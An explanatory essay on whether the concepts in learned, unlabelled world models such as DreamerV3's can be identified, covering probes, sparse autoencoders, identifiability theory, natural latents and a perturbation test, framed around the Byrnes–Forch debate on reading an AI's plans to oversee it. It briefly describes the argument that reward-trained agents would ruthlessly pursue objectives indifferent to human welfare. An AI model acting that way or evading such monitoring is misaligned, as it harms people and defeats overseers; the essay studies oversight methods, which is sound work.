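# Can the Concepts in a Large Unlabelled World Model Be Mapped?

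## What an unlabelled world model is and why anyone would want to read it

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the current situation and predicts what will follow, including the effects of the system's own actions. In an old-fashioned chess program, a programmer writes that part by hand and names every variable, such as one for the white king's square and another for whose turn it is. Most current systems learn their world model from data instead. Training produces a long list of numbers that changes with the situation and supports good predictions, but it leaves no record of what any of the numbers stands for. A model without such a record is unlabelled, and the internal variables, or patterns of variables, that it has learned are called its latent states.

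Naming the concepts in a world model could help people oversee an AI and set its goals. A system that plans compares possible futures before it acts, so an overseer who could read its world model might spot a collision or a theft among those futures in time to prevent it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI built on the learning principles of the human brain, explains the difficulty of setting goals in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series on brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). The things people would like an AI to pursue, such as solving Alzheimer's disease, are abstract concepts. A learned world model at best holds them somewhere inside a structure that no human wrote, so a programmer has no straightforward way to refer to them in code. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that if the model contains a concept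 of corrigibility (roughly, a readiness to accept correction), developers might be able to find it and make it the AI's goal.

A program can predict well without containing a world model that anyone could read. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?* (2025) defines a world model by a network's internals rather than its behaviour. It gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that predicts the next board perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table. It hardly helps to say that this program has a model of the game.

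### DreamerV3, from input to action

DreamerV3 is convenient for learning the vocabulary because its code is public, it trains on a single graphics processor, and researchers still build on it. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats Dreamer as a prominent baseline and works with three designs based on it. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration. *Nature* published a later version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in April 2025.

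Their best-known task was the video game Minecraft. The system received a 64-by-64-pixel image, a count of the items it carried, and readings for health, hunger and breath. It earned one point for each of twelve milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond. Every copy the team trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations. However, even by the end of training, only 0.4% of episodes produced one.

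At each time step $t$ the system goes through the same routine. It first updates a recurrent state $h_t$, a long vector that serves as memory, from the previous latent state and the previous action. An encoder then combines this memory with the new input $x_t$ and outputs probabilities for a set of discrete variables, and the system draws a value for each variable from those probabilities. Together the drawn values make up $z_t$. A further network, the dynamics predictor, guesses the same discrete variables from the memory alone, without seeing the input:

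$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $a$ is the action, and $\sim$ means that the system draws a value at random from the distribution on the right. The latent state is the pair $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$. In the 200-million-parameter version that played Minecraft, the memory has 8,192 units and each discrete variable can take 64 values. Other small networks use the latent state to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the input itself. The network that reconstructs the input is called the decoder.

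The dynamics predictor lets the system predict future states. During training, the input determines the discrete variables, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) explains. During "imagination", the field's word for running the model without input, the predictor's guess determines them instead. The system feeds each guess back in with a proposed action to get the next state, and repeats this to produce a sequence of future states called a rollout.

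Training reduces three quantities, called losses. The prediction loss measures the errors of the decoder, the reward predictor and the continuation predictor. The dynamics loss pulls the guess $p$ towards the encoder's answer $q$. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's answer towards the guess, making the states easier to predict. Training could reduce the last two losses by making the states constant, which would make them easy to predict but leave them with no information. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch both losses off once they fall below a small threshold.

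These formulas contain no terms for caves or creepers. If DreamerV3 has a latent state for "a cave lies ahead", that is because some pattern of numbers helped it redraw and predict images with caves in them. The pattern could be in one discrete variable or spread across thousands of memory units.

The decoder offers a partial view. Given five frames of video and a list of actions, the world model predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a walking robot, which a person can watch. But a picture doesn't show which variables carry which part of the scene, and some of what matters to a plan, such as whether a ledge is safe, may not be visible in it. Other systems lack even this view, such as TD-MPC2, a rival design that has no decoder (*VIGOR*, 2026).

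The choice of actions falls to two further networks. The actor is DreamerV3's policy, a learned rule that maps the current latent state to an action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The actor learns entirely from rollouts. Training takes a latent state from stored experience, lets the actor choose an action, asks the world model for the next state and reward, and repeats this for about fifteen steps. It then scores the rollout from the last step backwards:

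$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \big( (1-\lambda) v_t + \lambda R_{t+1} \big)$$

In this formula $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is the prediction that the episode continues, and $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, which accounts for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. The factor $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards slightly, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much weight the rollout gets relative to the critic. Training makes actions more likely when they score higher than the critic's estimate.

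For the purpose of reading plans, a planner is the part of a system that uses the world model to compare possible actions and choose among them. DreamerV3 makes that comparison during training. During play, its actor samples an action based on the current latent state, without lookahead. An overseer would find no list of options under consideration at that moment, and would have to run the world model forward with the actor to see where its actions were likely to lead.

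Other designs do compare futures at the moment of choice. MuZero uses tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences, predicts the outcome of each branch with a learned model, and picks the move whose branches look best. TD-MPC2 uses model-predictive control, which simulates many candidate action sequences a short way ahead, carries out the first action of the best one, and repeats the process from the new situation. *LaLa-World* (2026) adds a more recent family whose world models predict only future states. Its planners get no reward signal and instead search for actions that lead to a state matching a picture of the goal.

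On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping DreamerV3's latent states. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The states therefore likely reflect how the world looks more than what earns points, which would help anyone trying to separate the model of the world from the goals of the agent that uses it. The successor, Dreamer 4, goes further in this direction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that it obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded data, practising inside its world model instead of in the game.

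### Tools for reading latent states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known fact from latent states. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) contains a typical one, for simulated tasks in which an agent moves objects. For each task the researchers fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the latent numbers with a penalty on large weights:

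$$\hat y = w \cdot s + b, \qquad \text{with } w, b \text{ chosen to minimise } \sum (y - \hat y)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The target $y$ was the state of the agent, the object, the gripper or an irrelevant distractor. The probe's score was the share of the variation in $y$ that it explained on data it had not seen. A high score for the gripper and a low one for the distractor would mean that the latent state keeps information about the gripper but not the distractor, at least in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Probes need correct answers to train on, so they can find only facts that somebody thought of and could measure.

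Researchers also have to choose which of the model's internal values to feed the probe. For DreamerV3, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) used the memory vector joined to the probabilities of the discrete variables, and left out the values sampled from those probabilities. In the small version it studied, the memory vector had 512 numbers and there were 1,024 probabilities.

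A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the system uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing a latent state directly and observing what the system does. Suppose a probe has found a direction $w$ in the latent space that tracks lava. A researcher can replace $s$ with $s + \beta w$ while the screen shows only grass. If the agent backs away, the direction has some influence on its choice of action. If the agent walks on, the probe may have found information that the model stores but the policy does not use.

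Reading neurons one at a time would be simpler than either method, but it often fails, in large part because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features as directions at 120 degrees to one another: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. As long as only one feature is active at a time, a later layer can identify it. But the first neuron responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others, so no single label fits it. Networks can store many more features than they have neurons this way, provided that few features are active together.

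A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the packing. It is a separate network that takes a vector of internal activity $x$ and re-expresses it as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form it encodes and decodes like this:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

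ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$, often by a factor of ten or more, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of a penalty. The left-hand term rewards a faithful copy of $x$. The penalty on the sum of the features drives most of them to zero for any given input, in the hope that each surviving feature means one thing. The features still arrive without names. Feature 4,071 has a direction and a list of inputs that switch it on, and a person or another AI model must study those inputs and propose a label.

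### The exchange between Byrnes and Forch

Early in 2026 Byrnes published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He has in mind, roughly, an agent with an actor, a critic and a world model, trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward). DreamerV3 is a small example. Byrnes argues that such algorithms search for whatever actions maximise an objective, and will be indifferent to human welfare unless programmers prevent it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

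Valentin Forch, commenting on the post, agreed that training an agent end to end on reward makes it ruthless. He proposed that developers train the whole agent, discard the part that pursues goals, and keep the part that perceives and models the world. Classical planning algorithms, such as tree search, would then query the part that was kept. Under this proposal, the safety problem changes from making the AI do what people want to making its representations intelligible.

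Byrnes doubted that a system could do much of value without reinforcement learning, in which he included a mathematician becoming less likely to reuse a failed proof strategy on the next similar problem. He also asked what classical planning could mean when the world model would still hold millions of inscrutable, unlabelled concepts. Forch granted that the model would still be hard to understand, but thought it should be easier to understand than a world model combined with a policy network. Byrnes compared this to preferring a 100 km asteroid to a 150 km one when either would kill everyone, and replied that "easier" helps little without a workable plan.

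He illustrated the difficulty with a world model that is something like a Bayes net, a network of nodes whose links carry strengths of implication. It has 10 million unnamed nodes and a billion links. One link runs from node 1984357 to node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. It roughly encodes that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody looking at the network knows that. A plan in this system is a list of a few thousand node numbers.

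Byrnes asked how anyone would find out whether a given plan will kill 200 million people, and who would do the checking. He estimated that a person doing a task consults their world model perhaps five times a second and edits it just as often. An AI working at human speed would presumably do the same, which comes to 18,000 consultations and 18,000 edits an hour. Having people inspect each one would slow the system by many orders of magnitude. Automated inspection would need a method, and Byrnes asked Forch to describe one.

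Forch answered that the world model encodes states and actions, and that a search or a policy produces a plan by running on top of the model, so the plan isn't stored in it. He agreed that somebody would have to find out what the states and actions mean, and made three claims about how hard that would be.

- At any given time only a few high-level states are active, far fewer than a hundred. He appealed to introspection: how many things can a person imagine at once? A high-level state, in this usage, stands for a feature of the situation that many different inputs share, such as "a car is approaching".
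- Researchers can tell high-level states from the rest, for instance by checking which ones are robust to perturbations of the input. Changes of lighting or camera angle alter a great many numbers inside a vision system, and the state for an approaching car ought to stay as it was. Whether the states that pass such a test really are the high-level concepts is a matter for experiment.
- The work would be easier than what the AI company Anthropic does in its interpretability research on large language models. Earlier in the thread Forch had given his reasons: he expects a brain-like world model to be more compact than today's leading language models, and aligned with the human mind.

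With such a map, Forch would run a policy forward inside the world model and discard the policy if the rollouts looked suspicious.

The numbers on the two sides measure different things. Byrnes's few thousand nodes are everything in one plan, including details as small as hubcaps, and his ten million are everything the model could draw on. Forch's figure of under a hundred covers only the high-level states active at one moment. The perturbation test is supposed to get from the long list to the short one.

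Before this exchange, Byrnes had set out his general case against relying on interpretability in section 2.7.1 of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. He wrote the section because he kept meeting people who thought interpretability was a silver bullet, according to his announcement *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He allows that, given enough time, people could perhaps understand any particular entry in a brain-like AGI's world model, but he raises four objections.

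1. Some entries may resist description. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of learned rules of thumb that nobody, the salesperson included, can easily put into words, and a world model could hold many entries of that sort.
2. There are millions of entries. If one takes careful scrutiny, the total becomes unmanageable. At a minute for each of the 10 million nodes in his example, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years, before looking at a single link.
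3. The model keeps changing. A brain-like AGI would go on learning as it ran, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse its world model and its desires afresh.
4. Careful firms lose to careless ones. A company that keeps pausing its system competes with another down the block that runs 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

The same section discusses the comparison with language models, which Forch later pressed. Byrnes calls it a red herring because all four problems would need solving whether or not language models are even harder to read. He would use interpretability research as one component of a larger plan, but he rejects the idea that nobody needs to worry about safety because interpretability is tractable.

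## What mathematics says can be recovered without labels

Byrnes's imaginary network has a node for a brand of tyre, and Forch's perturbation test looks for a state that stands for an approaching car. Both pictures assume that a concept gets a state of its own, which somebody could then find and name. Whether training has to produce such states is a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the training method determine its latent variables uniquely, up to harmless relabelling such as a change in their order. For a model with parameters $\theta$, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the strict definition:

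$$P_{\theta_1}(x) = P_{\theta_2}(x) \ \text{ for all } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

In words, two different settings of the parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their example of a model that fails this condition is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so someone who sees only the printout can't tell a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 from a mean of 10 and a spread of 20, however many results they see.

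### Why observations alone leave the variables open

Suppose a driving scene has two independent factors, the distance to the next car, $s_1$, and the brightness of the daylight, $s_2$. Scale both so that each follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on how far a point lies from the origin. Plotted, the data form a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by any angle $\theta$:

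$$u_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta, \qquad u_2 = -s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta$$

Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2$, the new pair has the same density as the old one, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard Gaussians. If the camera turns the factors into images by some process $g$, a model that stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ can rotate them back, apply $g$, and produce the same images. The model fits the data equally well at every angle, including 45 degrees, where each stored number mixes the car and daylight factors equally.

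In the 45-degree model, a perturbation test that raises the brightness by one unit moves both stored numbers by about 0.71. A researcher who checked the numbers one at a time would conclude that neither is robust to lighting, although the distance to the car hasn't changed and can still be computed as $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$. A linear probe trained on examples labelled with the true distance would find it, because a weighted sum can undo a rotation.

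When the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, the factors can be recovered if they are not Gaussian. Two independent uniform variables with equal variance fill a square, and its corners show how far it has been rotated. Two such Gaussian variables form a round cloud, which looks the same at every rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to separate mixed signals, and it recovers the sources except for their order, sign and scale.

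Images are nonlinear mixtures of distances and brightnesses, and the method that works for linear mixtures fails for nonlinear ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA cannot identify the original variables when the samples are independent draws with no order in time. If you stretch each of two independent variables until it is a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching, you get two new variables that have the same joint distribution as the originals, even though each is a blend of both.

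Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement is the goal of having each learned variable follow one factor of the scene. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be blended in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old factor, almost everywhere, while the distribution stays the same. A method that uses only the observations therefore can't distinguish the original factors from the blended ones.

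The researchers then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random starts for every setting. The random start and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to train many world models and keep the readable one. But the theorem concerns arbitrary generating processes, and further assumptions about the world or the training method can rule out the blends.

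### What extra information restores

Order in time is one kind of extra information. If distance and brightness are independent, then the distance now is also independent of the brightness one second ago, two seconds ago, and so on. Each delay adds a condition that an incorrect pair of variables would have to meet. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these conditions are enough to recover the factors, up to a reordering of the factors and a monotonic transformation of each, when the factors depend strongly enough on their own past and are far enough from Gaussian. The model might therefore hold the logarithm of the distance instead of the distance in metres.

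Changing conditions help in a similar way. Suppose the factors vary more in some stretches of a recording than in others, and the researcher knows where each stretch begins. If there are more stretches than factors, and the stretches differ enough, the factors can be recovered up to their order and some function applied to each one separately. In the simplest models that function is the square, so a recovered variable for how far the car has drifted from the centre of its lane would not distinguish left from right. Any other observed variable that shifts the factors' distributions, such as the country in an international study, can replace the stretch number.

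More can be recovered from data that include interventions. Here, an intervention sets a factor of the world, for instance by moving a cup, and does not alter the numbers inside the network. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022) prove that perfect interventions, which fix a factor regardless of its usual causes, identify the factors up to order and scale. Their proof requires no assumptions about how the factors are distributed. With imperfect interventions, each recovered variable may remain entangled with a few others. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) explains that no method could recover the order or scale in its setting, because the factors are never observed and their numbering and units are therefore arbitrary.

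According to *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), recovering the latent variables up to order and scale by this route requires at least one intervention on each of them. A world with as many factors as Byrnes's network has nodes would need a very long programme of experiments, and some factors, such as what another driver intends, are hard to set by hand.

Several papers from 2026 apply this theory to a family of world models in current use. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has no decoder and learns by predicting the latent state of one observation from the latent state of a related one, such as the previous video frame. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder $f$ and a predictor $p$ make no errors, then neither do $A f(x)$ and $A\,p(A^{-1}z)$, for any invertible matrix $A$. Two separately trained models can therefore hold the same information in different coordinates.

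A variant called LeJEPA, which also pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, narrows the freedom to a rotation or reflection. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove this for a world of independent Gaussian factors that drift according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $z'$ is the next state, $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. A faithful copy of a factor has correlation $\rho$ with its own next value. A purely quadratic distortion has correlation only $\rho^2$, and a cubic one $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$ the three figures are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. LeJEPA's training favours agreement between neighbouring moments, so every curved distortion costs something, and the best solutions are straight copies of the factors, possibly rotated. The team also proved that, within the class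 of worlds they consider, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this works.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 4,096 factors almost perfectly. For a simulated arm with two joints, the result depended on the training data. A linear function of the true joint angles explained 95% of the variation in the latent state when the training frames came from Gaussian samples of the angles, but never more than half when they came from 10,000 episodes of an agent pursuing goals. The agent's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Still, a planner's data will usually look more like the agent's data than the Gaussian samples.

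Recovering the effects of actions requires data in which the action varies even when the state is the same. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* for a JEPA that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, in a world with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. If a car has always braked at red lights, its records can't separate the effect of braking from the effect of the light. A model trained on behaviour that hardly varies can have a small training error and still be badly wrong about actions that are rare in its data. The possible error is inversely proportional to the variation in the least-varied direction. Planners compare unusual actions as well as common ones, and their rollouts may be least reliable for the unusual actions, which are the ones an overseer most wants to check.

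The leftover rotation still mixes the car with the daylight. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to remove it without labels, using each factor's "footprint", the set of observed variables it affects. Say one factor affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, and another affects pixels 3 and 4, making five links between factors and pixels. After a rotation that blends the two factors, each new variable affects all four pixels, making eight links. The method searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If no two factors have the same footprint and no effects happen to cancel, this recovers each factor, up to order and sign. The method also works on a model that somebody else has already trained, so it suits the mapping problem.

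When two factors have identical footprints, blending them doesn't change the count, so only the pair as a whole can be recovered. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world might not produce such pairs. That seems reasonable for a cup and a knife, but it is less clear for abstract concepts, since tiredness and anger can each alter almost anything a person does. All the tests so far used simulated or rendered scenes.

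The formal result closest to Forch's perturbation test is in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). It concerns a model trained on altered versions of the same image. "Content" means the factors that the alterations leave unchanged, and "style" means those they may change. Under the paper's assumptions, the model can recover the content as a block that contains all the information about the content and nothing else, but the factors within the block may be mixed together in any invertible way. So invariance can separate the car, the pedestrian and the road from the lighting, but it isn't guaranteed to separate the car from the pedestrian. Different alterations could isolate different blocks, which would help, provided somebody can devise an alteration that changes one concept and leaves the others unchanged.

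Even if the factors were recovered up to order and sign, they would still be unnamed. Each node in Byrnes's network would represent one factor, but somebody would still have to find out that node 1984357 represents a brand of tyre.

### Natural latents

The results so far compare a model with the true factors of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) instead compares two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with quite different latent variables. For example, two models could track a ball that moves along a row of ten squares. One could store the ball's position and direction. The other could store, for every square, whether the ball is there and which way it is heading. Both predict perfectly, but "the ball is moving left" is a single entry in the first model, while finding it in the second requires checking all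 ten squares.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses. For this to hold when the observations are split into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, Alice's variable $\Lambda$ must meet two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, the two parts are independent, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Everything the parts have in common goes through $\Lambda$.
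- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one part, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, is at most a small number of bits $\epsilon$.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable region, and once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

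A biased coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.7 and is flipped 1,000 times. The first 500 flips will contain about 350 heads, give or take 10, so they give an estimate of the bias near 0.70, with a typical error of 0.02. The last 500 flips, the 500 odd-numbered flips, or any other half would give an equally good estimate, which is redundancy. Mediation also holds. For someone who doesn't know the bias, 350 heads in the first half are strong evidence that the second half will contain about 350 too, but once they know the bias, they learn nothing about the second half from the first.

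The redundancy here is only approximate, because no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder variable, the side that comes up more often, using two batches of 1,000 flips and assuming every bias is equally likely beforehand. After seeing one batch, a person has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

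Their first theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The mediator accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. A redundant variable can be worked out from either part alone, so it belongs to what they share, and the mediator must contain it. The uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable, given the mediator, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the coin example, the bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

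Therefore, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variables mediate between the same two parts, hers is a function of his. The converse also holds, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, and each trivially mediates. Alice's variable must then be a function of each alone, which makes it redundant.

Let Alice be a human overseer and Bob an AI, and this looks like a licence to map. Any natural latent in the overseer's thinking must also be present in the AI's model. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

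- Both must make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on how to divide the observations into those parts. An AI that predicts much better than people do breaks this condition on the very questions where it is better.
- The AI's variables must account for everything that links the two parts.
- A natural latent has to exist, and for many pairs of observations there isn't one, even approximately.

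The guarantee is also weaker than a map. If Bob's latent variable is the full record of the first 500 flips, the bias can be computed from it by counting the heads, but no number in Bob's model stands for the bias. The theorem gives no method for finding the function that recovers the bias, and that function might need the whole latent state as its input.

Redundancy gives a theoretical reason to expect some concepts to survive perturbation. If the first 500 flips are replaced with random noise, the coin's bias can still be estimated from the rest. Similarly, an approaching car can be recognized by its outline, headlights, shadow or engine noise, so an alteration that spoils one of these leaves the others. A fact about a single patch of pixels can be lost when that patch is altered. Wentworth and Lorell add that a system whose reasoning has to withstand errors in individual inputs should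 tend to track natural latents.

However, a network might read redundant information from only one place in the input, and whether trained networks use the other places has to be measured. Some redundant variables are also of little interest, such as the colour of a bicycle, one of the paper's own examples, which shows in every small patch of the frame. And some facts that matter a great deal have almost no redundancy, so a filter for robust states could discard them. For example, whether a gun is loaded may show in one small detail, and one digit separates a payment of 1,000 pounds from one of 9,000.

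### Reading a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent determines a model of its environment. A researcher can recover this model by giving the agent goals and watching which action it takes, without access to its internals.

Suppose someone wants to know how often a push opens a certain door. They offer the agent a choice of two jobs: push the door 100 times and have it open at most 60 times, or push it 100 times and have it open more than 60 times. A competent agent will start on the job that is more likely to succeed. By moving the threshold until the agent switches, the researcher can estimate the probability that a push opens the door. In general, let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate. For an agent that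 can follow sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent,

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.024 for one that can handle 1,001. These limits don't apply to an agent that optimises only the result of its next action, because it can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. For rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability itself, so a very capable agent's policy may not encode, for example, that one push in ten thousand brings the ceiling down.

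The team tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

This procedure recovers the real behaviour of the environment, up to an error. It does not recover the agent's own model of the environment, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this was not their aim. The real dynamics might even be more useful for checking whether a plan would do harm, but they don't show what the planner expects or where it is mistaken. A modified theorem does recover the agent's own model, assuming that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs.

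Neither version solves the labelling problem. The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment, and the researcher defines the goals in terms of its states, so a state such as "the door is open" has a name from the start. In Byrnes's network, the main difficulty is working out which states there are to ask about.

### A common format, and concepts without names

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that researchers may not have to inspect a world model state by state. He expects a channel to form between any two complex, specialised systems that work together, with messages in a stable format. An advanced AI's world model would have to serve many other parts of the AI, above all a planner that might need any fact for any purpose. In his example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them should notice that the argument is distracting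 its opponent, which requires a model where facts about chess and facts about moods are available together. Every concept would therefore need a format that the planner can use. Researchers who worked out this format could interpret the whole model at once, which would shorten the 83 years of node-by-node inspection.

Ruthenis also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that efficient concepts depend largely on the world rather than on the mind modelling it. If this is true, different AI systems should converge on concepts that people already have or would arrive at themselves.

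Ruthenis gives evidence against his own view. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model talks about Rome when asked about the tower, but it doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. It should do so if it kept its facts about Rome in one place. Edits to facts about cheese likewise fail to carry over to particular kinds of cheese. Ruthenis suspects that evidence for a unified model is lacking partly because researchers have failed to see it in today's systems, and partly because such a model becomes useful only at higher capability. He may be right, but then experiments on present systems can do little to confirm the idea.

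A further problem is that knowing a representation's format does not reveal its meaning. Scholars can read the Etruscan alphabet aloud, but most of the vocabulary is still unknown. DreamerV3 already has the sort of interface that Ruthenis describes, since its actor, critic and decoder all read the same latent state in the same layout. Researchers can use that public layout to find which numbers to examine, but not to learn what they stand for. A richer format, with recognisable marks for objects, properties and relations, would help much more, but nobody has shown that training produces one.

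Some of the entries might also have no human counterpart. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model partly by a simple map from the world to the model's variables. For the real world, where the map has no known mathematical form, one option they consider is to require a map that people can describe in terms they understand, though they admit that this class is vague. Under that requirement, a useful variable whose map people could not describe would not count as part of a world model, but the planner could still use it. Richens and colleagues point out that AI systems already solve prediction problems in domains that people cannot yet model.

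Natural latents give some idea of where to expect such concepts. If an AI's variable is a natural latent, and people have their own full explanation of the same observations, then the AI's variable is a function of theirs. They may have no word for it, but they could define it using variables they already have. This result doesn't apply if people have never explained the observations, such as subtle regularities in the data of a million patients, or if the AI's variable isn't a natural latent. A state that encodes such a variable might easily pass a perturbation test, but researchers couldn't train a probe to find it, because nobody could supply the correct answers. They could collect the inputs that activate the state and trace what the model predicts from it. An overseer would then have to judge any plan that relied on the state by the predicted consequences that people can name.

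## Testing which states survive changes to the input

Forch offered robustness to perturbation as one example of how researchers might tell high-level states from the rest, and he left the procedure open. A simple version would start with a set of scenes, say 1,000 frames from a driving simulator. For each scene the researchers would make 20 altered versions that ought to leave its meaning alone, by dimming the light, blurring the image a little or moving the camera a few centimetres. They would feed all 20,000 images to the world model and record every number in its latent state each time. Call each of those numbers a unit. (A model with memory, such as DreamerV3, would need short clips instead of single frames, because its latent state also depends on what came before.)

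Each unit then gets a score. Write $z_{sp}$ for the unit's value on version $p$ of scene $s$, and $\bar z_s$ for its average over all versions of that scene:

$$B = \operatorname{Var}_s(\bar z_s), \qquad W = \operatorname{mean}_s\big(\operatorname{Var}_p(z_{sp})\big), \qquad R = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

The between-scene variance $B$ measures how much the unit's value varies between scenes, and the within-scene variance $W$ measures how much it varies when a scene is altered. They add up to the unit's total variance, so $R$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of that variance that comes from the scenes. Doubling all of a unit's values leaves $R$ unchanged, so $R$ can be used to compare units with different scales.

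The five units in this table are invented.

| Unit | Between-scene variance | Within-scene variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of one patch of the image | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Car present | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Type of camera | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Light is red | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The first two units behave as Forch would hope. The brightness unit varies a lot between scenes, but dimming and shifting the image change it even more. The car unit is close to 1 in half the scenes and close to 0 in the other half, which gives a variance of 0.25. The alterations typically change it by only 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.01.

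A unit that never changes carries no information, but a test of stability alone would rank it first. For such a unit, this score is zero divided by zero. In practice, slight numerical noise could give the score any value, so researchers would have to discard units whose between-scene variance falls below some minimum.

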